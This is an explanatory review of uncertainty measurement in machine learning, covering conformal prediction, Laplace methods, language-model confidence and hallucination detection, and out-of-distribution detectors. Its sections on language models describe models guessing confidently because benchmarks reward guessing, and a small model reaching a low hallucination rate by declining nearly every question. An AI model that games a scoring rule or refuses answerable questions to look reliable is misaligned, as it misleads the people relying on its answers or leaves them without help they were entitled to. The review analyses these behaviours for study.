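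Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic" means. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more data would remove, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) points out that part of the mutual information can remain however much data of the same kind is added. If every dog in the training set stands on grass and every cat sits on a sofa, some ensemble members may classify by the animal and others by the background, and they will disagree about a dog on a sofa. A million more photographs of dogs on grass would not resolve that disagreement, but a few photographs of dogs on sofas might.

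The opposite failure, a score that is too low, is more dangerous for anyone relying on it. *Position* (2026) notes that the split assumes the model family can represent the process that produced the data. If it can't, all the members may agree on a wrong answer, and the epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defends mutual information but accepts that the measure has drawbacks and that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't be cleanly separated. It keeps the measure for its conceptual basis and its record in active learning and in detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. These reasons give reasonable support for using the score to rank cases, but weak support for reading 0.71 bits as an amount of ignorance. Even the ranking may depend on the data. *An Isotropic Approach* cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators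 do little better than chance when the inputs are truly ambiguous. Anyone who wants to use the split should test it on labelled cases from the intended task.

### Weight uncertainty in larger networks

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, and so does learning a distribution over every weight. The Laplace approximation avoids both by starting from a trained network. It places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, narrow in directions where a small change makes the fit to the data much worse and wide where it hardly affects the fit. The matrix that describes this curvature is hard to use with large networks because of its size, which is a trillion entries for a million weights.

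Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, compute only a handful of the most sharply curved directions, and do so without ever writing out the matrix. They then move the weights at random along those directions and watch how far the predictions spread. In direction j the variance is

σⱼ² = 1/(βλⱼ + 1/σ₀²)

where λⱼ is the curvature, σ₀² the variance under the prior, and β the weight given to the data. In standard Bayesian inference β grows with the number of training cases. If λⱼ and σ₀² are both 1 and β equals the number of cases, 1,000 cases leave a variance of only 0.001. Edeling and Coveney use the average loss in place of the summed loss, which removes the number of cases from β. With β at 1 the variance is 0.5, however many cases there are.

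This made a large difference in their tests. On strength measurements for 1,030 concrete mixtures, with a network of about a million weights, three directions were enough for the 90% intervals to contain 90% of the held-out values. The standard version reached only about 60% with fifty directions. But they chose the number of directions by adding more until the intervals covered those same held-out values, so the 90% isn't an independent check.

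The method also leaves out the flat directions, which the data constrained least and which could matter on unfamiliar inputs. Because the variance no longer shrinks as data accumulate, it isn't epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. Edeling and Coveney acknowledge that their version defines a different posterior from the standard one.

Edeling and Coveney's largest network, which writes molecules as strings of characters, had 1.6 million weights, far fewer than a modern language model. With its trained weights, 8,692 of 10,000 strings were chemically valid. Moving the weights along one direction reduced this to 6,863, and moving them along three reduced it to 4,435. Edeling and Coveney call this a study of sensitivity and did not expect it to improve the model's predictions. The approximation describes only weights close to one trained solution, and they leave its use on fine-tuned language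 models to future work. The science writer Roger Highfield (2026) notes in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's fabrications.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Unlike the methods so far, conformal prediction guarantees how often its output will be right. It does this by returning a set of answers instead of one. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it for a trained classifier roughly as follows.

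1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits the model's output badly. A simple one is 1 minus the probability the model gives to that label.
2. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training, the calibration set, and compute the score of the correct label in each.
3. Sort the n scores. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, k is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
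4. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox gets the set {cat, dog}, and one with 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets {cat}. If there are too few calibration cases, the set has to contain every label. With eight cases, for example, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score.

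When a model predicts a quantity, the score can be the distance between prediction and truth, and the set becomes an interval around the prediction. Dividing that distance by the spread of an ensemble makes the interval wider where the members disagree. If the threshold is 2 and the members' predictions of a concrete's strength have a standard deviation of 3 units, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 6 units. Conformal prediction can therefore scale a rough measure of uncertainty from any of the earlier methods to reach a chosen coverage.

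### Why the guarantee holds

The correct label of a new case is in the set exactly when its score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. Put the new score together with the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probabilities, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or less, which has a probability of 90/100. In general,

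P(correct label in set) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

and because of the rounding in k, the excess over 1 − α is less than 1/(n + 1).

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy. A ten-class model whose scores are pure noise would still reach 90% coverage by returning about nine labels on average. A better model reaches the same coverage with smaller sets. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which a shift in the inputs can break, and a score function that stays the same from calibration to use. Retraining the model changes that function.

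### Average coverage, groups and single inputs

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all cases. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is exactly 90%.

Real classifiers show a milder form of this. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) measured coverage on four large image collections. Among cases where the model's top answer was wrong, the sets left out the correct answer more often as the model's confidence rose. Users most need a warning when the model is confidently wrong. Temperature scaling did not remove the pattern.

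If the groups are known in advance, one can compute a separate threshold for each. The proof then applies within each group, but every group needs enough calibration cases. Kaur and colleagues instead let the threshold depend on the model's confidence and on a "trust score", which compares the input's distance to the nearest training example of another class with its distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. Coverage became more even on all four collections. On photographs of skin conditions, it also became more even across skin types, although the method had no information about skin type.

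No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every input and still be useful. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* for inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact input repeats. For any given input, the data can't rule out any label, however absurd, because the calibration set almost certainly doesn't contain that exact input. A method that guarantees this coverage for every possible distribution must therefore include each label at least 90% of the time. It does no better than a method that ignores the input and returns all labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

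For the same reason, a doctor who receives the set {flu, cold} can't conclude that this patient has a 90% chance of having one of the two. The 90% describes the procedure over many patients. A hospital can, however, measure coverage separately for different patient groups, and for small and large sets, and look at the lowest figure.

### How much the calibration set matters

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that could have been drawn. A hospital draws one, computes one threshold and keeps it, and the coverage it then gets may be higher or lower. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, that coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its standard deviation is

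√( k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)) )

For 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is √(90 × 10 / (100² × 101)), or 0.030, so coverage of 87% or 93% is not unusual.

| Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28th | 5.2 points | 15% |
| 99 | 90th | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 999 | 900th | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

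*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives the 15% in the first row and a chance of about 4% that coverage falls below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. Getting ten times closer to the target takes about a hundred times as many cases.

A team with few labels can choose a higher threshold instead. With 99 cases, using the 94th smallest score rather than the 90th gives coverage of at least 90% for about 94% of possible calibration sets, but makes the prediction sets larger. Checking coverage also takes labels. If a team calibrates on 99 cases and measures coverage on 100 others, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a result of 86% doesn't show that anything is wrong.

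Standard conformal prediction requires the coverage target to be fixed before anyone looks at the prediction sets. In *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe a physician who asks for 99% coverage, gets seven possible diagnoses, and lowers the target to 98% because that leaves only three. The choice is sensible, but the ordinary guarantee no longer applies because the physician chose the level after seeing the results. Their alternative compares the size of the new score with the average score instead of comparing ranks. This allows the level to depend on the case, though the sets are usually slightly larger at any given level. It also gives a different guarantee, that the chance of missing the truth, divided by the error rate the physician chose, is at most 1 on average.

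## How do language models express uncertainty, and how accurate is it?

Multiplying the probabilities a language model assigns to each token in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true.

Different wordings of a fact, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", share its probability, so the probability of one wording can be lower than that of the fact itself. Longer answers also tend to have lower total probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a total probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer only 0.12. Engineers therefore often average the log probabilities per token, which gives both answers the same score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this averaging has some practical success but little theoretical justification.

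A likely wording can also be false. Training text contains common misconceptions, and a model that imitates the text well will repeat them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained on error-free text would still make errors about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. A date is a likely continuation of a question about a birthday, whether or not the model has learned the right one. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

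Their theorem gives a lower limit on such errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model trained only to imitate that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact missing from the training text, and the model can only guess at those facts.

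### Confidence from a single answer

Sequence likelihood is the measure that takes the least computation, because it only averages the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. It requires access to those probabilities, and it combines uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing.

Using token probabilities to measure confidence also works badly after step-by-step reasoning. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow as its final answer, even if the reasoning was poor. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where they had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence.

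Asking the model for its confidence takes only a few extra tokens and works through any interface. The reply may be a number or a phrase such as "almost certain", which someone then has to match to a frequency. Both are generated text and follow human habits. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% of those from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

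A third method, called P(True), combines the two. The model generates several answers, which are listed with its main answer in a new prompt, and then labels the main answer true or false. The probability it assigns to the token for "true" is the confidence. The method requires generating several extra answers and usually including some solved examples in the prompt.

### Comparing repeated answers

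Repeated sampling estimates uncertainty without token probabilities. An engineer asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers agree. Counting is easy for multiple-choice questions, but for free text somebody has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

Farquhar and colleagues automated that step in 2024 with a measure called semantic entropy:

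1. Generate ten answers to the question.
2. Take each answer in turn and compare it with one member of every existing group. A second language model judges whether each of the two answers implies the other, given the question. If so, the new answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts its own.
3. Add up the probability P(c) of each group c. If token probabilities aren't available, use the share of answers in the group, which works about as well.
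4. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ P(c) log P(c).

One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model answered sometimes with KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes with KRAS G12D. Suppose ten answers fall into these groups:

| Meaning | Typical wordings | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C (right) | "KRAS G12C", "It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" | 6 |
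| KRAS G12D (wrong) | "KRAS G12D", "Sotorasib inhibits KRAS G12D" | 3 |
| EGFR (wrong) | "It blocks EGFR" | 1 |

The semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten answers are worded differently, the entropy over wordings is 3.32 bits. It would still be 3.32 bits if all ten answers meant KRAS G12C, but the semantic entropy would then be zero.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions and six models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy over wordings, P(True) and a classifier trained on the model's internal state all scored between 0.69 and 0.70, though P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

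The grouping can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the method put the answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as uncertain. Longer texts are harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. To handle this, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

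The main drawback of semantic entropy is the amount of computation it needs. Besides generating ten answers, it takes 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) addresses this with a Bayesian estimate that takes much less computation.

### Probes on the internal state

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains one to predict semantic entropy without repeated sampling after training. A correctness probe instead learns to predict whether the model's answer will be right, which requires questions with known answers. Both need access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers don't give.

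In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their probes read the model's internal state after the question but before the first word of the answer, so a system could decline before writing anything. From each set of questions, they used 700 questions to train the probes, 150 to set thresholds and 150 for testing. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, averaged over the four models.

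| Method | Extra work per question | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers and their grouping | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Almost none | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Correctness probe | Almost none | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy did best on average, but the ranking varied by model. On trivia, the correctness probe scored 0.89 and semantic entropy 0.84 for Qwen3 4B, while for Llama 3.2 3B the probe scored 0.81 and semantic entropy 0.88. A probe's performance also depends on the questions used to train it. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on.

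### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. They designed the measure to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and it does not help with misconceptions learned from the training data.

Phillips and colleagues show how this limits selective prediction. Suppose 40 of 100 questions get a semantic entropy of zero, and 6 of those 40 answers are wrong. An entropy threshold can accept all 40 or none, so the system can't get its error rate below 15% without refusing every question. In their tests, many of Qwen's trivia answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy near zero. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, thresholds that met a strict error target on the calibration questions let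 through clearly more errors on the test questions.

Combining semantic entropy with the correctness probe gives different scores to answers that entropy alone scores the same. For Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions, the actual error rate differed from the target by an average of 21.5 percentage points with semantic entropy alone and 5.7 with the combination.

However, adding the probe does not always help. It raised the AUROC of sequence likelihood in ten of the twelve pairings of model and question set, but it raised that of semantic entropy in only five and lowered it in seven. The largest drop was from 0.77 to 0.63, for Ministral on medical exam questions. With 150 test questions, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The blind spot follows from how entropy works, so larger models can have it too, but these results don't show how often they do.

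### Stated confidence on hard and easy questions

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of eleven models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to leading systems of mid-2025 such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3. Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and on spotting false answers, and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

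These sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built one called LifeEval in which they could vary difficulty alone. A model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It estimates the age at death and gives the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability that the age at death falls within any such range, so the researchers don't have to estimate accuracy from a limited number of right and wrong answers.

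| Allowed error | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Confidence rose by 46 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while the actual probability of a correct answer rose by 82. People show the same pattern, which psychologists have long called the hard-easy effect. The pattern probably arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so responds too weakly to difficulty.

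The reasoning models did much better, with an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval against 0.150 for the others. If a model's confidence never changed, its overconfidence would rise by one point for every point of added difficulty. It rose by an average of 0.17 points for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. For Claude Haiku 3 it rose by 0.996, which means the model's confidence was almost unrelated to difficulty.

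The hard-easy effect makes recalibration difficult. Lowering an average confidence of 88% to 79% takes a temperature of about 1.5, which moves confidence towards 50%. On LifeEval, both rows of the table need a temperature below 1, which moves confidence away from 50%. A correction fitted on one mix of questions could therefore worsen calibration on another.

LifeEval has some limits as evidence because it is a single, unusual task and the models may have seen the life tables in training. The researchers also kept only questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which cut the logic set from 230 to 86. They dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", although these also express uncertainty.

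### Forecasts of real events

A model may have memorised the answers to published test questions, but not the outcomes of events after its training ended. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) therefore builds a test, KalshiBench, from questions on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Five leading models of late 2025 forecast 300 events settled after 1 October 2025, 40% of which happened.

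Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.120. Part of that is sampling noise, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the same forecasts would have an expected ECE of about 0.06 on 300 questions. The model's forecasts were too extreme at both ends. Events it gave a 5% chance on average happened 19% of the time, and events it gave a 95% chance happened 70% of the time, although each group held only 20 to 36 events. Its Brier score was 0.227, only a little better than the 0.24 a forecaster would get by always saying 40%.

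Nel reports ECEs of 0.284 to 0.395 for the other four models, with GPT-5.2 the worst, but these figures are doubtful. The models had to give a yes-or-no prediction and the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 put 299 of its 300 probabilities at 50% or above. If those were probabilities of "yes", it would have predicted "yes" almost every time and been right on about 40% of the questions. But its predictions were right 65% of the time, so it evidently gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 seem to have done the same on many questions.

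It is safer to compare accuracy with average confidence in the chosen answer. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 12 for Kimi-K2, 15 for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen3-235B. All five were overconfident, but by much less than one would infer from the ECEs. Anyone who measures stated confidence should first check that the model's numbers match its answers.

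### Answering or abstaining in 2026

More recent figures for the strongest models measure whether they decline to answer when they don't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if confident and adds that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The test's main score is

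100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

and its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not get right.

In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 were the most accurate models, each answering 39% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and answered 36% correctly. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth.

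Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions that had become too easy, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and 79% accuracy. The change in questions can't explain the rise, because most models score lower on the new version.

Models have improved more clearly in knowledge than in holding back when they don't know the answer. Fable 5.2 scored 67 with 79% right, which means that about 12% of its answers were wrong. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

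A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer nearly every question. In an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 learned the right answer to every question on which it now abstains, its wrong answers would stay at 12% of the total, but its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 100%, because only the wrong answers would remain in the denominator. The share of wrong answers among those a model gives is more useful for deciding whether to rely on its answers. For Fable 5.2, that share is about 13%, leaving aside partly correct answers.

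None of these figures measures calibration. Each model makes one decision per question at an unstated level of confidence, so the results show only one point on the trade-off between errors and coverage.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is never worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way.

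OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table below show scores with 1 or 3 points subtracted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score without penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
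| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p then earns

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the paper prints 2 by mistake) and 0.9 gives 9. Stating the threshold matters because otherwise a model has to guess how cautious to be. A model that knows its own chance of being right can do as well as possible at every threshold, so testing at several thresholds is also a test of calibration.

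The main score of AA-Omniscience subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being correct is above 50%, but the prompt asks only for confidence and doesn't state that threshold. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall ranking of models gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and a low hallucination rate 5%. The ranking also includes 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, scored on accuracy alone.

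The arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong grading, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers training towards such tests. Comparing the two OpenAI models can't show this either, because they differ in many ways besides how their developers scored them. Researchers could test it directly by training the same model twice, once with a penalty for wrong answers and once without, and comparing how often each version abstains on new questions.

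## How does out-of-distribution detection work, and which question does it answer?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar data, because they can't collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input in advance.

Most detectors use an already trained classifier's logits, its features or both. The features are the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, from which the final layer computes the logits.

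### Scores based on the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's ordinary confidence. Using it for OOD detection assumes that a classifier is less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall size. The energy score keeps it:

energy score = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives a photograph of a cat logits of 12 and 7, and a photograph of an airplane logits of 6 and 1. Both photographs get a maximum softmax probability of 0.993, but their energy scores are 12.0 and 6.0. A detector that flags energy scores below 10 flags the airplane and accepts the cat. The energy score doesn't help if the airplane's logits are also large.

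### Scores based on the features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those of the nearest class, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Writing h for the input's features, μₖ for the average features of class k, and S for the matrix of variances and covariances within classes, the squared distance is

d² = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a departure of 2 from the mean adds 4/4 = 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance for the first feature and 4/0.25 = 16 for the second. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell curve. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein attribute its uneven results to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, and they largely fix the problem by rescaling every vector to the same length.

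The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training example. It does not assume that the features follow a bell curve. Its main weakness is that in spaces with many dimensions, a few training examples can become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

Hybrid scores combine logits and features. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, start from the fact that the logit of the predicted class depends on only one direction in the feature space. If w is the list of weights for that class, the rest of the feature vector is

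r = h − (h·w / w·w) w

This residual has no effect on the predicted class's logit, but the residuals of inputs that belong to a class tend to point in a similar direction. CORE therefore measures the cosine between a new input's residual and the average residual of its predicted class. Suppose w is (1, 0, 0) and the class's average residual points along (0, 0.8, 0.6). Inputs with features (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, −4) both get a logit of 3, but their cosines are 0.8 and −0.6, so the second looks out-of-distribution. CORE puts the cosine and the energy score on a common scale and adds them.

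The table gives AUROCs from the CORE comparison for separating familiar from foreign images, averaged over eight foreign datasets for each network. The three ResNets are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are transformers.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
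| Energy | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| CORE | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The nearest-neighbour score did worse than chance on ViT, partly because the ImageNet tests gave each method only about 1% of the training images for reference. With the full set, it reached 0.78, and CORE's average lead over Mahalanobis++ on ImageNet was about 1.6 percentage points, a real but small gain for the newer method. A score that works well on one network can fail on another. ComboOOD, which adds a Mahalanobis score to a nearest-neighbour score, reached 0.88 on ResNet-18 but only 0.71 on ViT with the small reference set.

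### Training on foreign examples

Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself. During training, engineers add a collection of foreign images and penalise the network for being confident about them:

loss = loss on familiar images + α · (log loss against an even split on foreign images)

Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with and without this extra term. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of foreign images, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. But training the network to be unsure about a wide range of images also reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on noisy or differently sourced images of the known classes.

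Engineers can also add a class for "none of these". Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The classifier put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Fitting a detector to one kind of foreign data can make it rate another kind as more familiar than the network's normal inputs. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested a detector that learns how to weight Mahalanobis scores from several layers of a network. On a transformer, it detected photographs of places with an AUROC of 0.99 after training on such photographs, but only 0.03 after training on pictures of house numbers. On an older convolutional network, the AUROC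 was 0.99 either way, but an engineer who doesn't know which foreign inputs to expect can't rule out the failure.

### Why foreign data can look more likely

A generative model learns the distribution of the training data, so it can estimate a probability density p(x) for any input x. A detector can flag inputs with a low density as out-of-distribution, but this method often fails with deep networks.

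For example, suppose familiar and foreign data are both normally distributed with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for familiar data and 0.1 for foreign data. Foreign points then cluster around 0, where the density of the familiar data is highest. A perfect model of the familiar data therefore gives a random foreign point a higher density than a random familiar one about 94% of the time. A detector that treats low density as the warning sign has an AUROC of 0.06.

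Something similar can happen with images when a model learns mostly how neighbouring pixels relate, which depends little on what a photograph shows. Li and colleagues found that a generative model trained on ImageNet could accurately reconstruct noisy pictures of textures it had never trained on. When used as an OOD score, the model's training loss was very poor at detecting those textures but worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals.

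A more accurate generative model doesn't necessarily detect foreign data better. In another of their examples, familiar data have a mean of 0 and foreign data a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model, centred on 0, gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92 because it effectively ranks points from left to right.

The ranking from left to right is better because it matches the likelihood ratio, p(x given foreign) / p(x given familiar). Zhang and Wischik defend such ratios as a principled method in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, and Li and colleagues also identify the ratio as the relevant quantity. But computing the ratio requires a model of the foreign data. Engineers have to use a stand-in for those data, and as with outlier exposure, the result depends on how well they choose it.

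### How researchers test detectors

AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at one threshold, the one that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. A detector can have a respectable AUROC and a poor FPR95. In the CORE comparison, all 17 scores had an average FPR95 above 58%, including those with AUROCs well above 0.8.

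Results also depend on how closely the foreign inputs resemble the known classes. Near-OOD tests use similar classes, such as a species of fish that is not among the known classes, and far-OOD tests use plainly different ones. For classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) counts close-up pictures of textures as far OOD and handwritten digits as extreme OOD.

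*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for EVA-02, the most accurate classifier in its comparison. For each test set, it reports the best result from 21 scores.

| Foreign images | Best FPR95 | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants (far) | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| Textures (far) | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| NINCO (near, checked by hand) | 16.9% | 0.967 |
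| ImageNet-OOD (near, checked by hand) | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| SSB-hard (near) | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (near, checked by hand) | 65.0% | 0.842 |

A team that has to choose its score before seeing the foreign images should expect worse results than these.

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that annotators assigned to a class outside the official 1,000. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Since the images of known and unknown classes come from the same collection, a detector can't succeed by picking up differences in how the photographs were collected. The test is deliberately hard, because it contains only images that people had mistaken for a known class. ImageNet's training labels probably contain similar mistakes, which would train a classifier to assign such images to known classes.

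Errors in the test sets can also make detectors look worse than they are. Some standard sets contain images that belong to a known class, so a detector loses points for correctly accepting them. In others, the distinction between known and out-of-distribution classes is very fine. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) gives the example of a cruise liner that counts as out-of-distribution when "ocean liner" is a known class.

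Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a larger error in a test built from scanned documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, much worse than chance, because the test counted memos as out-of-distribution although the network had been trained on them. After he retrained the network without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

### New classes and altered images

Researchers disagree about what a detector should flag. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024), earlier work concentrated on new classes (semantic shift), while later work, which aimed to detect failures, also covered altered images of known classes (covariate shift).

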